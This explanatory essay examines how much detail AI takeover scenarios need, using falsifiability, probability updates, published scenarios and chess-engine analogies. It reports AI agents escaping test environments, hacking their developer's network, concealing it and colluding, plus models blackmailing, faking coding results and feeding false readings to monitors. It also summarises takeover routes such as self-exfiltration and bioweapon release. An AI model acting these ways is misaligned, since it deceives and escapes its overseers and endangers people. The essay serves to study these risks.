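# The specificity dilemma in writing concrete AI takeover scenarios

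## Why takeover scenarios are criticised both for vagueness and for detail

An AI takeover scenario is an account of how AI systems could come to hold decisive power against human wishes. Most of these accounts involve superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Most also assume that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The accounts range from a sentence to a book, and the specificity dilemma is the difficulty of deciding how much detail to include. Critics object that a warning can't be tested if it leaves out the steps to a takeover, but when an author supplies them, critics object that such a long chain of events will probably never happen.

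A takeover need not end in extinction, since AI systems could hold power and leave people alive. But public argument usually conflates the two, and a warning of extinction brought the dilemma to a mass audience.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two Anthropic researchers backed him the same night, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, known as alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added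 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising highly capable systems, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that senior staff tend to worry more than junior ones.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Readers had some reason to listen, because that summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

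The three researchers made somewhat different claims. Coxon reported what his colleagues believe, Hubinger gave his own probability, and Marks included outcomes other than extinction. In the posts that the press quoted, none of them described a particular sequence of steps by which a takeover could happen. Coxon came closest when he wrote that coming systems would be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", but he did not say what they would do with these abilities. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said that the development of AI did not look very different from "Terminator".

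Journalists immediately asked for specifics, but they did not all want the same ones. Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called Coxon's post vague and unproven. She wanted screenshots, emails, a project someone could shut down and a law someone could pass. She also quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting". Both wanted evidence about how the companies behave, which a takeover scenario would not provide, however detailed it was.

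Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said in the same item that it would be reckless not to take them seriously. A companion piece, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, asked how AI would do it, "exactly", and answered with two broad paths. People could turn powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it, and only the second path is a takeover.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that people who work in AI have mostly predicted wrongly and that their jobs make them less reliable as commentators. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complained that the press had barely asked where the apocalyptic claims came from, and said the real dispute was about framing, not probabilities. Ball did not want more detail, and a better scenario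 would not have persuaded him. The dilemma applies only to critics who would in principle change their minds if somebody explained how a takeover could happen.

### Two objections and one target

A scenario's core claim is the general proposition its author wants it to support, for example "misaligned superintelligence would probably take control". The objection from vagueness is that no possible observation could falsify a core claim on its own. Even years without a takeover are consistent with it. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, AI professor Toby Walsh describes an especially evasive version of such a claim. He writes that some people who fear AI say nobody could foresee what a superintelligence would do to us, any more than the family dog could imagine thermonuclear war. Walsh calls this a catch-22. Critics cannot look for a weak step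 because the argument has no specific steps.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the academic literature. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that the futures these papers describe cannot be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. The finding is limited because their September 2024 search left out blogs and books, where, as they acknowledge, most of this debate takes place. Several of the most detailed takeover stories first appeared there.

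The objection to detail starts from the conjunction rule, which holds that several events together are never more probable than any one of them alone. A takeover route combines several steps, so it is never more probable than any single step. Critics can also attack each step separately, as Walsh does with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns all available matter into paperclips. Walsh points out that the factories would need planning permission, campaigners would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers. In his view, the story confuses intelligence with power.

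That remark reflects a broader disagreement about what AI is. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a tool, comparable to electricity, that institutions will absorb over decades and that people can keep under control. Proponents of the superintelligence view think AI systems may within years become agents that outmatch those institutions. Courts and planning offices would then slow them down no more than they slow a much stronger opponent in war.

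One author can face both objections at once. Within a few paragraphs of *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) faults Coxon both for offering no account of how AI would kill everyone and for probably holding a bad one. Marcus argues that even if machines want to take over, are superintelligent and nobody can unplug them, someone must still explain how this leads to everyone's death. He says he has never seen anyone do so with sophistication, and that Coxon certainly had not. The best attempt he knows is the story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He finds it weak and unconvincing, and presumes that Coxon relies on something like it.

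Marcus can consistently claim both that Coxon gave no account and that the best published account fails. But he is hard to answer in practice, because any detail Coxon adds to address the complaint about vagueness gives critics more to object to.

The blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) makes similarly opposed criticisms of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. He finds the group's November 2026 forecast update too dry, with the threat to human life buried under qualifications, and the endings of its scenarios too lurid. He declines to judge whether the predictions are true, so his complaint concerns tone and not probability.

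Walsh's article lists five scenarios roughly from the vaguest to the most precise, and says that the order also runs from least to most probable. The conjunction rule would make this impossible if the scenarios were one story told in more and more detail. They are different stories, so the ranking breaks no rule, except perhaps in its first entry, "We'll never know". If that entry means that AI kills everyone by some means or other, it includes the other four scenarios and cannot be less likely than any of them. If it means that AI does so by a method no human could have thought of, Walsh may well be right to rank it least probable.

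### Four levels of specificity

The least specific scenarios contain only an outcome. For example, Wennerberg quotes posters by the protest group Stop AI that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". The slogan includes nothing about what would have to happen first.

A general mechanism gives a reason to expect the outcome without saying who does what. The standard example is the essay *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that machine learning makes society much better at pursuing what it can measure, such as a lower number of reported crimes, than what it wants, such as less crime. As more of the world runs on such systems, in his account, people gradually lose the ability to steer it. He also warned that training may produce systems that seek influence for themselves because doing so earns good scores. The essay doesn't name a company or depend on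 a particular weapon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, offered a much shorter mechanism in September 2026. In his view, an AI system pursuing the goal people gave it may derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of them (Jason Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

More specific scenarios describe a particular route to disaster. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, many AI systems, rather than a single villain, cause the disaster. Companies adopt software that recommends management decisions. Those that hand over more of their decisions outcompete those that hold back, until automated firms trade mainly with one another and nobody can tell whether their production still serves people. That production eventually uses up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. *It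 Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, instead follows one model that escapes from a training run and spreads, with links to real machine learning papers throughout the plot. Both stories are detailed enough for readers to dispute them step by step.

A dated scenario ties events and quantities to particular months or years, so readers can later check its accuracy. The best-known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025). In one of its endings, an AI kills most people with biological weapons.

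A scenario can be specific in one respect and vague in another. Coxon's sentence gives a deadline, the end of the decade, but no route, while Gwern's story has a route but is set in "20XX". Some parts of a route can also be more exact than others. *Stuxnet not Skynet*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with what it calls "a Paul-Christiano-scenario", an automated economy that people cannot follow without AI help. The AI systems then feed false readings to the human experts who monitor them, much as the Stuxnet computer worm deceived technicians at an Iranian nuclear site. The essay is deliberately casual about the killing itself, on the grounds that by that stage there are probably many ways to do it. All its detail concerns how humans lose control, so a critic like Marcus, who asks about annihilation, would find little on the part he cares about.

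### Forecasting, illustrating, preparing

How much detail is enough depends on what the author wants the scenario for.

A forecaster who wants to be right and to let other people check needs dates and quantities but not atmosphere, because every further claim is another chance to be wrong. Too little detail is also a problem. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, because that figure allows a chance of nearly 90% that nothing of the sort happens. Other people's numbers are no easier to check. Axios lists estimates from Hinton's 10–20% to the 99.99% of the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and quotes Hinton's opinion that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. A forecaster who wants the forecast to be checkable before any takeover has to predict events that would come earlier.

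Other authors write a story to illustrate one of many possible routes to takeover, not to forecast what will happen. The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is of this kind. One such story is enough for a reader who cannot picture any route, provided it has no gap that the reader must take on trust. It needs detail at the steps readers doubt. Marcus grants motive and superintelligence for the sake of argument but still wants the last step explained, while Walsh doubts a much earlier step, in which a clever system has to get its way in a world full of lawyers. Dates add little. Incidental details, which an author could change or remove without weakening the core claim, make a story readable but also add little to the explanation. Readers often judge such stories as predictions anyway, and authors sometimes encourage this by presenting a story as what is coming, then calling it only an example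 when someone attacks a step.

A third use of scenarios is to help planners work out what they would do. Planners may reasonably spend time on a route they think improbable if the damage would be great and the precaution cheap. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, takes roughly this approach. He doubts that forecasts of extinction help policymakers and examines possible routes instead. A planner needs detail at the points where somebody could step in, including which system is involved, what it has access to and who supervises it.

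The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, shows how useful that kind of precision can be. He argues that the September warnings were really about one kind of program, which repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries out the answer. It becomes dangerous when its operators give it hacking tools, remove the model's safeguards and let it run unsupervised for days. This narrow description leads to a specific remedy, which is to stop making such programs more powerful. Newport does not believe that they can become superintelligent on their own, so he has replaced the core claim with a smaller one. Someone who holds the original claim would say that his remedy addresses this year's danger but not the larger one. Still, he comes much closer than Coxon did to the actionable specifics Forlini asked for.

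Bareis and colleagues doubt that scenarios can help forecasters or planners here, because they judge the uncertainty too great for anyone to reduce the possible futures to a manageable number and assess each. If they are right, a planner who prepares against five routes to takeover cannot tell what share of the danger those five represent. Bareis and colleagues would rather study the conditions that any such future presupposes, such as the infrastructure AI systems run on and the institutions that deploy them. An author could accept that advice and still write a story, by detailing whatever the takeover could not happen without and leaving the choice of weapon open.

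## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

Anyone writing a takeover scenario first has to decide what it should show. People use scenarios to support at least four different claims, and an observation that refutes one may not affect the others.

| Claim | Example | What would count against it | When anyone could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Some route to an AI takeover would work | A proof that AI cannot far outmatch people, or long and competent searches that find no workable route | At any time, though failed searches never settle the matter |
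| Likelihood given superintelligence | If anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, it will probably take over | A superintelligence of that kind that leaves people in charge | Directly, only after someone builds one |
| Mechanism | AI systems will hide their aims during testing and act on them once nobody can stop them | Reliable inspection of capable systems that finds no hidden aims | Now, if the mechanism should already operate in weaker systems |
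| Date | AI will take over by the end of 2030 | People still in charge on 1 January 2031 | On that day, or sooner if the author names earlier milestones |

These claims are easy to confuse. Coxon reports that his colleagues think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Because of the word "could", a 2030 without catastrophe would not refute this claim, even though it names a date. Similarly, an author who wrongly predicts a takeover by 2030 can retreat to the claim that a takeover is possible, which the missed date barely affects. An author can honestly believe both claims, but readers need to know beforehand which one the author is defending.

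Yudkowsky and Soares defend a very strong version of the claim about likelihood. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their central sentence, that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. This is falsifiable in principle, because people surviving alongside one such superintelligence would refute it. But the claim sets no time limit, so a defender could always say that the AI is waiting. And if the claim is true, nobody will be left to record the result. A stall in AI research wouldn't count against it either, since it concerns only what happens if somebody succeeds.

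Mechanisms are usually easier to test early. Researchers can look for influence-seeking, which Christiano warned of, in models far too weak to take over. Finding that it never happens would not count against his other mechanism, the gradual loss of human steering. Dates, like those in *AI 2027*, are the simplest claims to test.

### Why a possibility claim survives every search

The philosopher of science Karl Popper pointed out that general claims and existence claims behave differently under test. One black swan refutes "all swans are white" and proves "some swan is not white". No number of white swans can prove the first claim or refute the second, because the next lake might have a black swan on it. "Some route to takeover would work" is also an existence claim, so critics could find a fatal flaw in each of a thousand routes without refuting it. This difficulty follows from the logic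 of existence claims and isn't a trick invented by people worried about takeover.

A failed search can still make the claim less probable. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the existence of a non-white swan, and thinks a survey would have an 80% chance of finding one if it existed. If the survey finds nothing, the probability should fall to about 17%. If a second independent survey of the same quality also finds nothing, it should fall to about 4%. In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *q* is the chance that the search would succeed if the claim were true, the probability after a failed search is *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). With a poor survey that had only a 10% chance of success, 50% falls to just 47%.

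When capable people look for takeover routes and find none that work, their failure is evidence against such a route to the extent that they would have found one if it existed. People who fear superintelligence think that humans are bad at anticipating something much cleverer than themselves. They may be right, but then they need some other reason to believe that a route exists.

Neither the claim that superintelligence is out of reach this century nor the claim that it is achievable should be accepted by default. Sceptics sometimes misuse Popper by treating the first claim like "all swans are white" and accepting it until someone produces a counterexample, in this case by building a superintelligence. An opponent could equally argue that if superintelligence is out of reach, some barrier must make it so, and that everyone should assume there is no barrier until someone identifies it. When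 people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole, physicists worked out in detail why the probability was tiny, rather than replying that nobody had proved the danger.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask why Yudkowsky and Soares's theory about what current training methods produce predicts so little about the systems those methods have already produced. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence. But if the theory makes testable predictions only about superintelligence, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". The three have an interest in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work.

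In the book's online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite six cases involving existing systems, including an early version of Claude Opus 4 that blackmailed and schemed in tests, a Claude model that faked its results on coding problems, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They think these cases fit a theory of "alien drives", which holds that an AI's goals overlap with helpfulness in ordinary conditions but diverge from it elsewhere.

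Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because companies train for it. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The cookies are consistent with such a plan, but they consider the suspicion implausible without specific evidence of one.

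These complaints don't fit together very well. If the absence of plots counts against the theory, then the theory does make a prediction about present systems, and its problem is that the prediction is failing. Part of the charge still stands, because it concerns how the theorists respond to surprises, which can be a fault even if their theory is testable. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily companies would make them friendly, and that after each surprise the two said their views had been compatible with it all along.

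The supplement contains something close to a test. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI that truly wants to help and one with strange drives would act alike in typical use, so they look at edge cases, where they expect the two to differ. Good conduct in strange, high-pressure situations should therefore count against their view. They also call language models "noisy sources of evidence" and warn that lessons from them may not carry over to superintelligence, but that caution has to apply to both good and bad behavior. If seeing an AI misbehave makes a theory more probable, then looking for misbehavior and not finding it must make the theory less probable, though perhaps by much less. Someone who cites blackmail in a test as support can't dismiss the result if later models stop doing it.

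Vasco Grilo's repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026 prompted a long argument. Some readers told Barnett and colleagues that logical arguments count as well as experiments, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. One thought the word "alien" a red herring, since a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. A defender of the essay objected that this replaces Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with a different one. The objection seems correct, but an author is free to defend the replacement, and it may be the better argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also separates the question of whether an AI's motivations are alien from the question of whether it is dangerous. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with alien motivations could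 be safe, but shares their alarm at the prospect of having to try it.

Another reader disputed that Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit badly chosen rewards. Researchers had already run into the problem by 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. A successful prediction deserves little credit if everyone in the field already expected the result.

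S.K., a user on the forum LessWrong, replied to the essay line by line. S.K. points out that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model with such ambitions would gain nothing by trying. In terms of the swans, looking for plots in today's models is a survey unlikely to succeed, and finding none should barely change anyone's mind. Finding one should change minds more, because hardly any rival theory predicts it. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be much comfort, since they did not stop the Germans from endorsing Nazism.

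Barnett had made a narrower version of the charge before this essay. He accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to people who were highly confident of doom and rarely made new predictions about the years before it. He argued that a model of the world good enough to justify that confidence should also produce predictions that let outsiders check it.

Yudkowsky answers this sort of complaint by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the paths to them. This is sometimes true. An atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, even though nobody can predict the minute. But physicists know this from a well-tested law of decay, and Barnett saw no comparable argument that AI development has one predictable endpoint. Confidence about an endpoint also tends to bring some expectations about the path. For example,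 an engineer who is sure that a dam will fail can usually say which gauges should move first.

A better reply to Barnett is that people can only test a prediction against a rival one. The pessimists made risky predictions compared with those who thought capable AI agents were a century away, and they did well. But Barnett also expects very powerful AI, though he thinks it will probably go fine, and he and the pessimists may predict much the same events until very late. If so, neither side has tested its view against the other's, and the lack of evidence does not favour either.

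The criticism of naive Popperians undermines the essay's cookie comparison, at least in part. Poisoning seems implausible because everyone has long experience of co-workers and baking. Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so a lack of specific evidence doesn't make doom implausible in the same way. But Barnett and colleagues offer evidence for safety rather than simply assuming it until someone proves doom. Their main evidence is that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and patching them. Treating the two hypotheses fairly also does little for Yudkowsky and Soares, who would still need a lot of evidence to show that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

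### How two camps read the same incidents

The break-outs that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 gave both camps new evidence. In August the company reported that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had also broken into its own systems during internal tests and had sometimes tried to conceal it. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), some agents collaborated with one another, and others cheated on tasks unrelated to security.

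In September, independent researchers traced more of this activity on public websites. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, in which agents left links to help one another. It also describes more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving Iowa cancer statistics. OpenAI regarded an earlier incident on a German wiki as misalignment, according to a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

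Someone who already expects a takeover will see these incidents as early signs of how it would happen. The agents did things their developers had not intended, some hid what they had done, and they worked together without anyone telling them to. A sceptic can accept all of this and note that the agents seem to have been trying to finish their assigned work, including the cancer statistics, and that people caught them. Barnett and colleagues had already named cheating of this kind among the most plausible future risks because existing systems do it, so they could reasonably say that they expected these incidents too.

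Neither camp should change its view much because of these incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by 2026 under the pessimists' theory and a 75% chance under the sceptics' theory. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should now favour the pessimists' theory by 55% to 45%. The incidents are alarming for other reasons, but they do little to settle this dispute. It would be more informative to know whether agents gathered access that their tasks did not require, and whether concealment came back after OpenAI had trained against it, but the camps would have had to say in advance what they expected on those points.

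### General arguments and specific ones

An author could avoid relying on disputed evidence by arguing only that AI could transform the world this century, so influencing its development is one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. A more specific argument adds a scenario, such as Christiano's, and the claim that most of the future's value would be lost if it came true. The general argument is more robust because experts who disagree about every scenario can still accept it, and refuting Christiano's scenario would not refute it.

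The general argument that AI could take over doesn't tell anyone what to do. A doctor who says only that something is seriously wrong is less likely to be mistaken than one who names the disease, but only the second can prescribe a treatment. It is therefore tempting to persuade people with the general argument and then have them work on a specific scenario.

Using a general argument to win support for a specific response can be a bait and switch. A legislator might come to agree that AI will matter enormously, while her own worry is autonomous weapons. If an adviser then asks her to fund research on whether language models deceive their trainers, nothing she has accepted supports that choice over a weapons treaty. People who favour starting with the general argument say that it should only persuade her to look into the subject, and that she should choose a response after hearing the specific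 cases. This is a fair answer as long as she does hear them and can reject them. For the same reason, an author who names no route to takeover can't use the general argument to recommend a safeguard that would block only one route.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Claims like "Advanced AI will have alien goals and will turn on us when it is strong enough" are common, but no observation before a takeover would conflict with them. If a weak system behaves well, someone who believes the claim can say the system is not yet strong enough, and if it behaves badly, they can count that as confirmation.

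The wording is the first problem. *2025 in AI predictions* warns that "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, becomes a less useful term as time goes on, so that forecasters need to define their predictions in terms that somebody can check. "Advanced AI" has the same weakness, and the dispute over MechaHitler shows that people can't agree on what counts as "alien". The sentence also mixes a claim about likelihood with a claim about mechanism. Separated and stripped of those words, it might become:

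> If developers build superintelligence with current training methods, it will probably take over, because these methods produce systems that knowingly break rules when they expect to get away with it, and more capable systems still do this.

The second half should already be visible in existing models, so it can support an interim prediction, one that can be checked well before any takeover. The number of reported incidents is a bad measure for this, though an obvious one. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Anthropic's documents account for 21 and an OpenAI blog post for the other three, which probably reflects who publishes more than whose models behave. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest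 general-purpose models 15 days to report serious ones. If the United States adopted a similar law, the count would rise even if the models improved.

A rate on a fixed set of tasks avoids this. The author could predict the following:

> An outside evaluator gives new flagship models from three leading developers the same private set of tasks, in which breaking a stated rule makes success easier and nobody appears to be watching. The models released in 2028 will break the rule and conceal the violation at least half as often as those released in 2027.

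A reader who shares Mechanize's confidence in patching should expect a steeper fall. An author who thinks the models will recognise the test and behave well during it has to say so now and name other evidence to look for, such as what researchers find when they examine the models' internal workings.

The author should also say how much the result would matter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the author gives the mechanism a 50% probability, and thinks the prediction has an 80% chance of coming true if the mechanism is real and a 30% chance if it is not. Success would raise that 50% to 73%, and failure would lower it to 22%. Suppose also that the author puts the chance of takeover, given superintelligence, at 90% with this mechanism and 20% without it, because other mechanisms might also lead to takeover. The overall chance of takeover then starts at 55%. By early 2029 it should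 have risen to 71% if the prediction came true or fallen to 36% if it did not, and critics can hold the author to the new figure.

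## Deciding whether to name a route at all

An author can state the core claim precisely and still decline to describe a route. In 2021 someone asked Paul Christiano why people worried about AI had written so few concrete accounts of how it leads to catastrophe. He guessed at several reasons, most of them mundane. Such stories are hard to write and take a long time, and it isn't clear what anyone would do with one. Any detailed story written in a reasonable time will look obviously wrong to some reader with the right background. This is demoralising, especially if other people then treat the mistake as refuting the author's whole view. Christiano also thought that many people interested in the subject expected AI to improve so quickly that there would be little story to tell.

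These reasons do more to explain why writers have not named a route than to justify it. Gwern, the AI Futures Project, and Yudkowsky and Soares have all since taken the time to write such scenarios, and Christiano himself thought that they could be useful to sceptics. Someone who finds the work too slow can reasonably do something else, but that does not give sceptics any reason to believe that a route exists.

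### Fear of rebuttal and fear of misuse

A more tactical reason for refusing is that critics will say any route the author names could be blocked. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's story, in which an AI called Sable hides its intentions, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus answers that researchers could take warning signs more seriously, and that AI companies and laboratories could tighten their security. Someone who refuses to name a route would reply that this misses the point, because an AI that found one route blocked would try others.

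That reply works well for the laboratories. If Sable could not start a pandemic, it might find another weapon, and the core claim would still hold. The reply is weaker for the theft and the hidden intentions, because a great many routes rely on the AI getting a copy of itself out of the company and planning without people noticing. Kraus also suggests using cheap language models to check an AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice, which would help against most plots. He found these points by going through the story obstacle by obstacle. If Yudkowsky and Soares had not written the story, their argument would have been harder to attack, but readers would have learned less about where a defence might work.

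Some details could also help someone do harm, and true information of this kind is called an information hazard. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states will build software that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself, and that they could lose control of it. They include an example of such an attack, with a footnote discouraging readers from using it as a guide to building their own at home, which acknowledges the hazard but does not reduce it.

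The risk of misuse is a good reason to leave out methods, but rarely a reason to leave out the whole route. *AI 2027*, for example, has an AI release a biological weapon without explaining how to make it. This won't satisfy a critic like Marcus, who wants the last step explained. An author could show that step privately to a few specialists and publish their verdict, but other readers would have to trust the specialists.

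### Predicting the winner without the moves

A popular argument for refusing to name a route is an analogy to chess. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares humanity facing an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. According to the blogger titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Miles thinks it pointless to go into the details of such a fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

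The underlying idea started as a problem for storytellers. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge never wrote the story he considered important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge dates his first printed piece on the subject to January 1983. His later essay *Technological Singularity* says that authors who tried to tell specific stories about future technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". *Vinge's Principle*, on the reference site Arbital, mentions a rule for fiction named after him, that characters can't be smarter than their author.

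Yudkowsky developed this into an account of prediction. Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Weaker players therefore can't foresee its moves, but they can be fairly sure that it will beat them. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. As an opponent becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about what it will do but more confident about the outcome.

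The Elo system, which chess players use to rate themselves, puts a number on that confidence. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Equal players each expect 0.5. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so *E* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the chess engine Stockfish a rating of 3700, a little over 800 points above the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen holds. In 100 games against Carlsen at his peak, Stockfish should score about 99 points, perhaps from 98 wins and two draws. Carlsen would know this before the match and still be unable to say how he was going to lose any particular game.

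*Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to explain where this confidence comes from. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move. Another program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random with those same probabilities. The spectator expects the same next move, with the same probabilities, from either program, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed very unlikely, it has probably found something good that the spectator missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The spectator is relying on the knowledge that Deep Blue picks its moves because they help it win, which the probabilities don't include.

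Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains what else such a forecast needs. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. That prediction is falsifiable, since they could end up somewhere else. He can make it because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets. Someone who forecasts an AI takeover needs similar knowledge, because saying that the AI "would find a way" assumes that it wants control, or something that control would help it get, and that it is skilful enough and understands the world well enough to succeed.

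Vingean uncertainty is a good reason not to predict which route an AI would take, but an author can still describe one that would work. A spectator who spots a forced checkmate knows that the grandmaster can win, even if the grandmaster wins another way. Similarly, if a human can think of one workable route to takeover, a superintelligence has at least that one available and would probably choose a better one. An author who has a good route can therefore present it as the least the AI could do. Without one, the author has to rely entirely on evidence about the AI's skill.

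It also makes little sense to withhold the same route both because nobody could predict it and because it is too dangerous to publish. An author can keep a route secret only if somebody has already thought of it, and a route that no human can think of can't help a terrorist.

### Chess with missing pieces

The figure of 0.99 depends on conditions that don't hold for a takeover. Elo ratings come from the results of past games, all played under fixed rules with the same pieces on both sides. Neither humanity nor a superintelligence has a rating. A real conflict has no fixed rules, and a new AI might begin with far fewer resources than the governments and companies it had to overcome.

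Chess players can at least change the starting material by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts with pieces missing. titotal estimates a personal rating of about 1100, against 3549 for Stockfish 14. By the Elo formula, titotal should score about one point in 1.3 million games. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, simply by playing safe and exchanging pieces until the extra queen decided the game. By the same formula, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so with an extra queen titotal performed like a player rated above 3900. When Stockfish was missing a rook instead, titotal needed about 50 games to get a single win.

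Stockfish was the wrong engine for the experiment, so the result is weaker evidence against Miles than it seems. Stockfish looks for the best move against a perfect opponent, but a player who starts a queen down needs to set problems that a human will get wrong. Volunteers have since adapted a different engine, Leela Chess Zero, for games at odds. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, says the volunteers trained each version on roughly 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically against programs that imitate human players. A new search method gained another 150 Elo points against people online, according to *Search-contempt* (2025).

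Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. If that means a rating of about 2300, the formula predicts that an 1100-rated player would score one point in about 1,000 blitz games, compared with nine points in ten games against Stockfish. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 to 14.

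Humans do much better when they have longer to think. In Jerusalem, Leela played without a rook against humans, with 90 minutes for each player. It scored 22 points from 31 games, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. In blitz games against top grandmasters with the same handicap, its results correspond to 2909. Kaufman generally loses to the queenless engine at blitz but generally beats it in slower games. The online results may also overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning often stop or choose a harder handicap, and that many copy Leela's fast play when they could take their time.

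These games are evidence that resources matter. With a large enough handicap and enough time, people beat an engine that would easily beat them from an equal position. But experts can badly misjudge how much is enough. Kaufman writes that two years before the Jerusalem match, nobody in the project imagined that strong players would struggle even with an extra queen. They found out by playing a million games, which nobody can do with takeovers. The AI would lack practice too, since Leela learned its tricks over many games against imitation humans and a real AI might get only one attempt.

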